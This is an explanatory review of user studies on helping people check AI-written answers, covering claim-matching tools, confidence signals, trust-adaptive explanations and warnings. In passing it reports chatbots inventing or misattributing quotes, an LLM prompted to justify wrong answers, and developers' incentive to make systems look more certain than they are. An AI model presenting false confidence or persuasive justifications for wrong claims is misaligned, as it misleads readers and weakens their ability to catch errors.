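Someone who opens a source link still has to find the relevant passage, which can take several minutes in a long paper. Some newer tools show the relevant passages beside the answer, and some also mark claims that seem to lack support. These tools could make each check quicker and show readers which claims to check first.

### How PaperTrail matches claims

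Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested a tool of that name, which compares a chatbot's answers with a set of research papers, claim by claim. It works in three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro goes through each paper and lists its claims. Each claim has to be a single statement that makes sense out of context and that evidence could confirm or refute. The system then looks for sentences in the paper that resemble the claim closely enough to count as possible evidence.
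2. When a user asks a question, the chatbot answers it, and a separate prompt splits the answer into claims and evidence.
3. The system picks out the paper claims that are relevant to the question. Gemini then pairs each claim in the answer with a paper claim that means the same thing, if there is one.

To measure how closely two texts resemble each other, the system converts each into a list of numbers (a vector) that represents its content, then calculates

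similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors a and b. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. A sentence counts as possible evidence for a paper claim if it scores above 0.75. Evidence in an answer gets a warning if it scores below 0.55 against the evidence from the papers. The researchers chose the lenient 0.55 threshold after trying the system on five examples, partly to avoid showing users too many warnings.

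Clicking a claim in the answer shows the matching claim from the paper and the evidence for it. Relevant paper claims appear on teal cards if the answer includes them and on red cards if it doesn't, and a bar shows how many it includes. The red cards could help readers notice omissions, but even a good short answer will leave out some relevant claims, and readers have to decide which ones matter.

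In tests on two existing collections of claims, the extraction step recovered 62% of the claims in one and 88% in the other. These tests didn't cover the matching step, so it is unclear how often a claim with a warning lacked support.

### Lower trust but no more editing

The participants, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, based on four papers about Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism. Each participant used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary citations for the other, and had about 20 minutes for each. The ordinary citations were better than most source links, because clicking on a sentence showed the source passage.

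| Average | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Messages to the chatbot | 3.67 | 4.08 | 0.438 |

PaperTrail lowered trust by 0.54 points, or 0.44 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0 points. However, participants didn't edit the drafts significantly more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance as

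reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

They ignored common words such as "the" but kept words such as "not". Someone who changed nothing scored 1.

With 26 participants, the study could have missed a useful change in editing. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a change had to be at least 0.57 times the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores. The paper doesn't report this standard deviation for reliance, but the spread of the scores suggests it was between about 0.26 and 0.36, so reliance would have had to change by about 0.15 to 0.20. The results are also compatible with PaperTrail having reduced reliance by about 0.1, or roughly 30 extra words changed in a 300-word draft, which would be enough to correct several claims.

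Edit distance is also a poor measure of whether people fixed errors. Suppose a draft has 180 words left after removing the common ones, and a participant corrects five wrong numbers. Their reliance score is 1 − 5/180, or 0.97, which is much higher than the average participant's, even though they used the tool as intended. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the edited drafts, so people using PaperTrail may have made better edits, even if they didn't make more of them.

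PaperTrail marked claims in the chatbot's answers, not in the drafts that participants edited. To check a claim in a draft, a participant had to ask the chatbot about it, wait about 90 seconds for a reply, inspect the marked claims and compare them with the draft. Participants sent about four messages per draft, so they probably left many of its claims unchecked.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning an unfamiliar interface left participants with too little time and attention for editing. More than half mentioned the time limit, and one said they "depended on the AI more" because of it. This is probably their best-supported explanation, although participants rated the workload of the two versions almost identically.

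They also suggest that people may have left the text alone because they trusted PaperTrail to alert them to problems. This is less convincing, since the warnings didn't apply to the draft. They add that the tool may have made some people more trusting and others less, so that opposite changes in editing cancelled out. Reliance scores did vary more with PaperTrail (a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.21), but in a group this size that could be chance.

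Participants rated the LLM as a whole, so the fall in trust doesn't show that they had learned to discount errors selectively. They may have trusted it less because they saw red cards for harmless omissions. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who took part, mostly for signs that they hadn't engaged with the task or the tool, so ordinary users may use PaperTrail less than these participants did.

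### Coloured underlines that raised trust

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, used the same rating scale and found the opposite effect on trust. Their 26 participants, who worked in fields such as film and journalism, developed story ideas about climate change with a chatbot that quoted from 162 documents. In one version, the system searched for each quote in its source and underlined it in green for a close match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking on a quote opened the source at the right place. Average trust was 5.11 with the underlines and 4.58 without them (p = 0.036).

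The two tools may have moved trust in opposite directions because of what they displayed. In one, about 94% of the quotes had a green underline, while the other, PaperTrail, showed a red card for each relevant claim that an answer left out. Neither study varied how accurate the AI was, so they don't show whether these tools lead people to trust a more accurate AI more.

The underlines drew attention to quotes that were usually wrong. Among people who looked at both kinds, each low-confidence quote received 3.24 mouse hovers on average, compared with 0.86 for each high-confidence one. The researchers checked all 84 quotes underlined in yellow or red, and 79 were wrong. The chatbot had invented 37 of them and attributed 36 to the wrong source. But a green underline means only that the words appear in the document. The chatbot could still have taken them out of context or drawn a conclusion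 that goes beyond them.

It is less clear that people checked more sources. Xu, Zhao and colleagues report that participants hovered over citations 21.35 times on average with the underlines and 3.46 times without. This comparison is misleading because 525 of the 555 hovers in the underlined version were on the underlines themselves. Hovers over the numbered citations, which both versions had, fell to about one per person. Participants opened 2.58 sources on average with the underlines and 1.77 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

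### Passages, full articles and AI explanations

Neither of the two studies described so far measured whether the tools helped people reject wrong answers and accept right ones. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured this in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which AI-written explanations made people worse at detecting errors. Their 162 US participants judged 15 AI-generated answers about three general-audience articles on threatened species. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators reduced attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the wrong answer claimed a 70% drop in predator sightings.

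One group checked the answers against a PDF of the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that a standard word-matching search ranked closest to each answer. A third group saw an LLM's explanation of each answer.

The paper reports how often people judged answers correctly (accuracy) and how often they accepted them (acceptance). If a is the share of right answers accepted and b is the share of wrong answers accepted, then

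accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3b

The share of wrong answers that people accepted is b = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. For the PDF group, acceptance was 71.5% and accuracy was 85.7%, so people accepted about 26% of the wrong answers.

| What people could see | Time per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
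| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 90.9% | 26.3% | 64.5 points |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84.1% | 19.3% | 64.8 points |
| LLM explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98.1% | 59.5% | 38.6 points |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.08), but over-reliance differed a lot. People with an explanation accepted nearly every answer, although they should have rejected 30% of them. They also trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the PDF group did (5.4 compared with 4.1 on a 7-point scale). People with three paragraphs told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people with the full article, and took 28% less time.

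The explanations may look worse here than they would in a fair test. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed the LLM to justify every answer, right or wrong, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. An AI that looks for errors might help more, while one that defends its own summary could have about the same effect as these explanations.

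The paragraphs may also be less useful than the full article for checking research summaries. On simple answers, such as the location of a study, people's accuracy did not differ significantly with what they could see. On answers that were lists or summaries, such as the main finding, people with the full article were more accurate than those with an explanation, and possibly more accurate than those with three paragraphs (p = 0.08). Most claims in a research summary are closer to these lists and summaries than to the simple answers, and research papers are longer and harder than the articles tested. Irons and colleagues also excluded responses from people who mostly hadn't looked at the evidence, so the results describe only those who had.

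### Who checks

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let people decide whether to check a chatbot's answers. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three of them. Participants could open a Google search with a button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Eighty-two participants visited at least one non-AI website for every question, while 63 never visited one.

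Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people visited such a website (p = 0.92). Checking seems to have been mostly a personal habit rather than a response to answers that looked wrong. People did check somewhat more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this suspicion also made them less likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. People who knew more AI terms, such as "token" and "hallucination", did better when the chatbot was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right.

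Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. They conclude that prior trust affects checking, but they measured trust after the questions, so some participants may have lost trust because they checked and found errors.

Visiting more ordinary websites didn't predict higher accuracy, but this doesn't mean that checking is useless. The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but many websites wrongly name Asian elephants, from a better-known 2006 study. A quick search could therefore have confirmed the chatbot's error. People may also have visited more websites when they were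 stuck.

People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall. But they weren't more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more than usual, so the tools may not be the reason.

These participants probably checked more than most people do. They knew the extension was recording them, they earned a little more for correct answers, and most people who started the survey dropped out when asked to install the extension. Even so, the chatbot had linked to only about 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited.

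A tool could instead require people to check. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* with CoSLR, an AI system for systematic reviews, which use a documented method to find and assess the research on a question. Users have to approve the search strategy, select the papers and validate the final report. After a session of about 15 minutes, 63 people rated how much they trusted the generated summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two (34.9%) gave a 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral and 19 gave a 1 or 2.

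Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third of participants would accept the summaries unchecked. But they asked participants about trust and didn't observe what they accepted, and nobody completed a full review. With 63 participants, the true share could plausibly be from 24% to 47%. The observed share was lower among researchers (30.0%) than among others (43.5%), though this difference could be due to chance.

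The result still suggests that a mandatory step doesn't ensure that users really check, especially since they can pass each of CoSLR's checkpoints just by confirming. The researchers propose making users open a cited source or confirm specific claims at the stages where errors would do the most harm.

### When a check is worth the time

Readers may skip checks because they trust the AI too much, but skipping a check can also be reasonable. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an error would cost the reader an hour, and a ten-minute check catches 80% of errors. The average time that the check saves is

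0.05 × 0.8 × 60 minutes = 2.4 minutes

The check takes ten minutes, so the reader loses 7.6 minutes on average by doing it. In general, a check is worthwhile if

chance of an error × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of the check

Changing one number at a time shows what would reverse the decision.

| Number | In the example | Check pays off if |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 5% | It is above 20.8% |
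| Cost of an error | 60 minutes | It is above 250 minutes |
| Time for the check | 10 minutes | It is below 2.4 minutes |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | Never, since even 100% saves only 3 minutes |

The decision whether to check a claim can change if the check becomes much quicker or if an error would do more harm, but not just because the check becomes more thorough. Someone about to spend months on a project that depends on the claim should check it, while someone who is merely curious can reasonably leave it.

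Based on the results from Irons and colleagues, if 5% of answers are wrong, checking one against the full article is worth the time when an error would waste more than about 21 minutes. With three paragraphs, the threshold falls to about 14 minutes. Checking with an LLM explanation is also quicker than using the full article, but people miss so many errors that the threshold is 21 minutes again.

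These figures leave out the harm of rejecting right answers. If people given three paragraphs behaved the same way when only 5% of answers were wrong, they would reject almost four right answers for every error they caught. The paragraphs would then be the better choice only if each rejection led to a quick second look.

A reliable warning can help more than a quicker check because it shows the reader where errors are likely. About 94% of the quotes marked yellow or red in the storytelling study were wrong. If a claim has a 94% chance of being wrong and the other numbers stay the same, a ten-minute check saves 45 minutes on average. By the same calculation, a ten-minute check is worthwhile even if only slightly more than one in five warnings is right.

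Readers usually don't know the chance of an error, and those who miss most errors will underestimate it. The error may also waste other people's time rather than their own. A researcher who cites an unsupported claim might lose no time, while ten later readers lose half an hour each. The error then wastes 300 minutes in total, so a ten-minute check would save 12 minutes on average, but the researcher who does the check gains nothing from it.

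## Showing how confident the system is

The warnings in PaperTrail and the coloured underlines in the storytelling study came from comparing text with its sources. Warnings can also come from the system's own confidence. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched that confidence seemed to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

A general caution that AI makes mistakes applies equally to every claim, so on its own it can produce only uniform discounting. A confidence signal sorts claims into groups with different error rates, which makes selective discounting possible. Suppose a signal marks a share h of the wrong claims and a share f of the right ones as doubtful, and the reader rejects every marked claim. The reader then accepts 1 − f of the right claims and 1 − h of the wrong ones, so

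discrimination = h − f

In a summary with 90 right claims and 10 wrong ones, a signal might mark seven of the wrong claims and nine of the right ones. A reader who rejects those 16 claims has a discrimination of 60 points, and only 3 of the remaining 84 claims (3.6%) are wrong. If the signal marked 16 claims at random, the share of wrong claims would stay at 10% on average, and if it marked only right claims, the share would rise to 11.9%. The signal therefore has to mark a larger share of the wrong claims than of the right ones.

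Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which claims to doubt. For example, a system that is right 90% of the time could show 90% confidence on every claim.

### Red and green numbers

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues tested whether people act on a confidence signal (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, 2025). They ran two online experiments in spring 2023, in which US participants chose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. Each task named two SUVs, and the better one had more cargo space for its length.

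The first experiment had 90 participants and five tasks. Some used a traditional search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered questions without links. The last task included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner because the tool often confused its seats-up and seats-down cargo space.

People using the LLM took 1.6 minutes per task on average, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using the search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first four tasks (95% with the LLM and 92% with the search engine). On the last task, 47% of the LLM group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search engine group.

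The LLM's answer depended on how people phrased their question. It gave 27 of its 51 users a wrong answer on the last task, and all 27 followed it. Most of the people who asked a single question and got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the task. LLM users and search engine users rated their results as equally reliable, so those the LLM misled probably hadn't noticed.

The second experiment, with 120 other people and three tasks, added colours to the measurements in the tool's answers. Spatharioti and colleagues used the older GPT-3 because it gave them the probability of each token. They coloured each measurement by the probability of its whole-number part, so the colour of "47.2" depended on how likely the model had been to write "47". For measurements below 1, they used the digits after the decimal point. A probability of 50% or less made the number red, and a higher one made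 it green. One group saw both colours, one saw only red, and one saw plain text.

| Colours | Right choice on the third task | Reliability rating (1 to 5) | Experience rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Red and green | 58% | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Both versions roughly doubled accuracy on the task where the tool often erred. The groups were small, so the true gain from red and green together could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 53 percentage points. On the two easier tasks, accuracy was high in all three groups.

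The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who saw the colours and began by asking for the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question in the second task, where the answer was usually right. In the third task, where the answer was usually wrong, 15 of 31 did. Without colours, almost nobody asked again in either task. The colours therefore helped people discount answers selectively, although about half of those with reason to ask again didn't.

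None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. Li and Aral's highlighting lowered people's trust in whole answers, while these colours changed what people did with particular numbers but had little effect on what they said about the tool. The task may explain why the results differ, since one of the numbers in red determined which vehicle was better and people could look it up again in seconds.

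The design also made the colours and asking again unusually helpful. A hidden prompt gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the third task. Its numbers were therefore usually right when green and often wrong when red, and anyone who asked again in the third task was using a model that now had the correct measurements. An ordinary chatbot may repeat its error when asked a second time.

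The method also suits measurements better than research claims. A measurement has one correct value, so a low probability usually means that the model spread its probability across different values. For a finding, it may only mean that the model could have used several good synonyms. Spatharioti and colleagues add that token probabilities don't necessarily match accuracy, and that later training on people's preferences can make the match worse. They cite earlier research on AI-written code in which highlighting the parts that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting the low-probability parts.

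### Signals straight from the model

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested confidence signals without arranging for them to be accurate. Their 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which got four right. They could also open links or search the web. A quarter of the participants saw no confidence information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words.

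The word scores came from token probabilities, and the other two from asking the model how uncertain it was. For a word made of k tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₖ,

uncertainty = 1 − (p₁ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

This averaging can hide doubt. If the model gives the first part of a drug's name a probability of 40% and each of the two remaining parts 99%, the whole name has a probability of 39%, but the displayed uncertainty is only 27%. The first part determines which drug the model names, and the other two are easy to predict from it.

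No version reliably improved accuracy. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often than showing no signal did, possibly because most words in a fluent sentence are easy to predict, so a wrong answer still looks mostly certain. The single score and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers but no more likely to agree with the AI. People shown the diagram also did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, so the diagram seems to have replaced checking instead of prompting it.

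Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard for any signal to raise accuracy. The poor quality of the signals is another likely reason. The researchers didn't select answers by how good their confidence scores were, because they wanted to reflect current methods, which often give high confidence to wrong answers.

### Labels that match the advice and labels that don't

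Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, compared accurate and misleading confidence labels. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They first answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was a script that gave the right answer to ten of the puzzles.

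The researchers called a label calibrated if it was high on right advice or low on wrong advice, and miscalibrated if it was low on right advice or high on wrong advice. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated labels, and the other five had medium labels.

| Result | Calibrated labels | Miscalibrated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after seeing the advice | +20 points | +2 points |
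| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Usefulness rating (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

The 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gain is 18 to 23 points, while the 2-point gain could be zero. Automation bias is how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice, divided by how often they kept the right answer. Conservatism bias is how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice, divided by how often they accepted the advice. A value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the better choice.

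Misleading confidence labels did harm mostly by making people reject good advice. When correct advice was labeled low-confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer rejected it far more often than they accepted it. Labeling wrong advice high-confidence more than tripled automation bias, but the measure stayed below 1, meaning that people who already had the right answer usually kept it.

Misleading labels didn't lower average accuracy, probably because wrong advice can lower the score only of someone who started with the right answer, and few participants did. In a pilot study, people working alone solved only about 26% of the puzzles. Misleading labels could do more damage to readers who know the subject.

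Every participant used the same AI, and the researchers divided its puzzles into groups afterwards, so the experiment doesn't compare a system with good labels to one with bad labels. The groups contained different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order, so some of the difference may come from how hard the puzzles were. Someone who used a system with consistently misleading labels might learn to ignore them, at least if they found out the correct answers.

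The results clearly show that people follow confidence labels whether or not the labels are accurate. Participants also rated advice with a high-confidence label as much more useful than advice with a low-confidence one (2.48 compared with 1.87), while ratings differed by only 0.12 points between accurate and misleading labels. Developers who want satisfied users may therefore have a reason to make a system look more certain than it should.

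A confident tone can also reduce checking without changing how much people say they trust an answer. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers looked for mistakes in an AI's step-by-step reasoning. Confident wording reduced the odds that they noticed an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but had no significant effect on their trust ratings or their agreement with the conclusion. A reader who would notice half of the errors in neutral wording would notice about 38% of them in confident wording.

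### Changing the help to fit the user's trust

People's reactions to an answer's confidence signal depend partly on how much they trust the system at that moment. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, therefore changed what the AI showed according to the user's current trust. Lay people with university degrees answered school science questions, and doctors chose between four possible diagnoses for simulated patients. Each group had either 30 lay people or 20 doctors, and each person worked through 30 problems.

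For every problem, the participant gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and a confidence percentage, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. That rating determined what appeared with the next problem:

1. If trust was below 5, the AI added reasons why its answer was right.
2. If trust was above 8, the AI added reasons why its answer might be wrong.
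3. Otherwise, it showed only its answer and confidence.

The thresholds came from a preliminary study of how trust affected reliance when the AI and the participant disagreed. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

When trust was low, showing reasons in favour reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, showing reasons against reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing the same explanations with every problem helped less, and the doctors made worse decisions when every problem came with supporting explanations. Applying both parts of the rule gave the best overall results.

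These experiments used a simulated AI that was right 64% or 71% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested the rule on science questions with a real LLM, Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered each question ten times and gave its most common answer, with the share of attempts that reached that answer as its confidence. The figures below cover cases where the person and the model had disagreed and the person's trust was very low or very high.

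| Measure | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final answers | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Over-reliance plus under-reliance, low and high trust together | 83.5% | 68.2% |

The last row implies that discrimination rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points. This suggests that the rule did more than push people towards the AI when they trusted it little and away from it when they trusted it a lot, because that alone could have reduced one kind of mistake while increasing the other. Perhaps people could tell a strong reason from a weak one. For example, when the question was which property makes water good at dissolving salts, the AI correctly answered strong polarity, and its counterargument was that low pH might also help some salts dissolve.

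Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. When the AI added supporting reasons, participants had to wait 15 seconds before making their final choice. In another experiment, a ten-second pause at moments of high trust reduced mistakes even when the AI gave no explanation. A message that the AI was thinking, shown at moments of low trust, did not reduce mistakes.

The comparisons at extreme levels of trust rely on few people. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated over-reliance and under-reliance separately for each person, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough problems of the right kind. The rule can also change people's trust, so the moments of low trust in one group may not match those in the other.

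Applying the rule to research summaries would be difficult. If a system is right 95% of the time, high trust is reasonable, and most of the counterarguments would be against true claims. The system would also have to know how much the reader trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from people's past interactions, and the estimates correlated only weakly or moderately (0.25 to 0.51) with the trust ratings people gave. Every problem in their work had a known correct answer, which a summary tool wouldn't have. Asking readers for a rating after every answer would work, but few would put up with it.

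### Confidence scores in a long report

A deep research report may contain a hundred claims, so a single score for the whole report would do little to help readers decide which claims to discount. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that scores individual claims instead. One part of the system divides the topic into sections, and another researches each section in a loop of thinking, searching and reading. After each step, a component trained for this purpose gives a confidence score, which is higher when the sources consistently support the conclusion and lower when they are thin or contradictory. The scores appear after the claims in the finished report, where anything above 6 counts as high and anything below 4 as low.

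The score reflects how well the evidence collected so far supports a conclusion. Yuan and colleagues write that it doesn't directly estimate the chance that the final answer is right. It could therefore be high for a false claim that several websites repeat. An omission has no score, because there is no claim to attach one to.

The only test of the scores' accuracy used difficult search questions with short answers, not claims in reports. The agent's calibration error was 0.34, only slightly better than that of the general-purpose models Claude 4 Sonnet (0.36) and GPT-4o (0.39), though the paper calls it low. If this normalised measure can be read like the ordinary one, the agent's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 34 percentage points on average, which is too large a gap for readers to rely on the scores.

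Another problem appears in a sample report about three investors, where scores differed much more between the sections on each investor than within them. All six scores for Duan Yongping were between 6 and 8, all six for Warren Buffett were between 3 and 5, and all eight for Charlie Munger were 3 or 4. A reader who rejected every claim with a low score would lose half of the 20 scored passages, including the one on Munger's advice to invest only within one's "circle of competence", which is among his best-known ideas. That reader would be closer to discounting two sections uniformly than to discounting doubtful claims selectively.

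The paper's discussion of the sample doesn't match the scores either. It gives Buffett's preference for companies with lasting competitive advantages, such as Coca-Cola, as an example of a high-confidence claim. In the report, the statement of that preference scores 5 and the passage on Coca-Cola scores 3.

According to the paper's abstract, the method "significantly increases user trust", but the paper describes no experiment with human readers. Its evidence is benchmark results and a comparison of sample reports. Even if readers did trust the system more, that alone wouldn't show that the scores work. *DualStake* (2026), which adds confidence estimates to each step of a deep research agent's search, notes that confidence calibration for such agents has received relatively little attention.

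Even good scores would leave a reader of a long report with a lot to check. In the earlier example, the signal marked 16 of 100 claims, including seven of the ten errors. Checking those 16 at ten minutes each would take two hours and 40 minutes. Sixteen claims chosen at random would take just as long to check and contain only one or two errors. The signal would still miss three errors, and readers might trust the unmarked claims more than they would have without it.

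The closest test with readers of long AI-written text comes from Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*. They first asked 12 people to read LLM-written biographies and explanations and highlight anything that seemed uncertain. The readers were suspicious of very precise details as well as vague ones, and some couldn't decide whether they were uncertain about a passage. When they knew little about a subject, they often doubted the text in general instead of particular points. A signal on individual claims could be most useful to readers in this position.

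Mei and colleagues then built a tool that groups doubtful passages, ranks them by priority, explains the possible problem with each and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen people used it to check long answers when they didn't have time to check everything. They checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding than with a version that showed only confidence cues. This suggests that confidence cues alone leave readers with too much to sort out. However, both versions had a confidence signal, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers of a long text do better with confidence cues than with none.

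## Warnings and training

A fixed warning, such as ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, is much easier to provide than a confidence signal because it is the same for every answer. It doesn't show readers which claims to doubt, but it could still help if it prompted them to check. Training takes longer than reading a warning but can also teach people how to check answers and where errors are likely.

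### ChatGPT's warning and medical students

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that always argued for the other diagnosis, and they could change their answer. The researchers randomly assigned students to see the feedback with or without a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

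Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning couldn't lower their trust further. In earlier research, people moved on average about 30% of the way towards an advisor's answer, while these students moved 15%. But those experiments used other tasks, and the students may have resisted because they had just committed to a diagnosis in their own field, not because they distrusted ChatGPT.

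The trial's title states its finding more firmly than the data support. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so if students change 15.3% of their diagnoses without a warning, the rate with one could plausibly be between 8% and 32%. The warning may also have affected how students thought. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT when they had seen the warning, compared with 51% when they hadn't (p = 0.059).

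The trial also couldn't have detected selective discounting. The researchers gave each case symptoms that fitted both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's advice was never clearly right or wrong.

### A reminder that helped on one task

In another experiment, a disclaimer seemed to help. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 US adults two difficult LSAT logic questions and asked them to estimate from photographs how many chickpeas were in one jar (403) and how many jellybeans were in another (856). Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and answered again. They earned a small bonus for correct answers.

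One group saw plain advice. A second group saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it, because the AI might not know the full context. A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, based on the model's token probabilities. A fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so participants had to work the answer out.

The table covers only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it.

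| Task | Version | Followed advice that was better than their own answer | Followed advice that wasn't better | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| LSAT | Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| LSAT | Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| LSAT | Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jars | Plain advice | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
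| Jars | Reminder to verify | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Jars | Highlighting | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Jars | Unstated answer | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

On the LSAT questions, people who saw the reminder followed less bad advice and no less good advice, which fits selective discounting. On the jars, they followed both kinds of advice somewhat less, which is closer to uniform discounting. The difference probably comes from what people could check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument, so people reminded to verify the advice could do so. Many of the beans in a photographed jar are out of sight, so people could respond to the reminder only by trusting the advice less.

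The LSAT result is fragile, though. Bo and colleagues ran 12 tests comparing how often people followed good and bad advice, and only this one was significant (p = 0.04). The p-values also seem to be one-sided, since none is above 0.5, and a two-sided test would roughly double them. With about 170 usable answers in each group, the true gain in discrimination could be anywhere from roughly zero to almost 40 points.

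Final scores on the LSAT questions didn't differ significantly between the groups either, partly because participants got only 36% of these questions right on their own. When they followed bad advice, they were often replacing one wrong answer with another.

The reminder may have helped people judge how confident to be, as well as whether to follow the advice. When people given the reminder followed advice on the LSAT questions, their confidence rose less if the advice was wrong than if it was right. No other version had this effect. Overall, people's confidence on these questions rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one.

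### Why one warning seemed to work and the other didn't

The two results are compatible. The reminder's effect on bad LSAT advice corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.62, within the range consistent with the medical trial. ChatGPT's warning could therefore have reduced reliance by as much as the reminder did without the trial detecting it.

There are also reasons to expect a real difference. Bo and colleagues' participants who saw plain advice followed more than half of it even when it was bad, so there was plenty of over-reliance for a warning to reduce. The medical students, by contrast, kept their own diagnosis about 85% of the time. They had probably also seen ChatGPT's standard warning many times before, whereas the reminder was new to Bo and colleagues' participants and appeared at the end of each answer as part of the AI's own text. Finally, unlike the medical cases, the LSAT questions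 had a right answer that careful reading could reveal.

If this explanation is right, general warnings work best for people who rely heavily on AI, aren't yet used to the warning and can check the answer quickly. Many readers of research summaries rely heavily on AI but are already used to the warnings and can't check the answers quickly.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to chatbots that companies and public bodies offer to customers, patients or students. They conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They cite the medical trial and an experiment by Spearing and colleagues. In that experiment, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular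 pieces of AI-generated misinformation.

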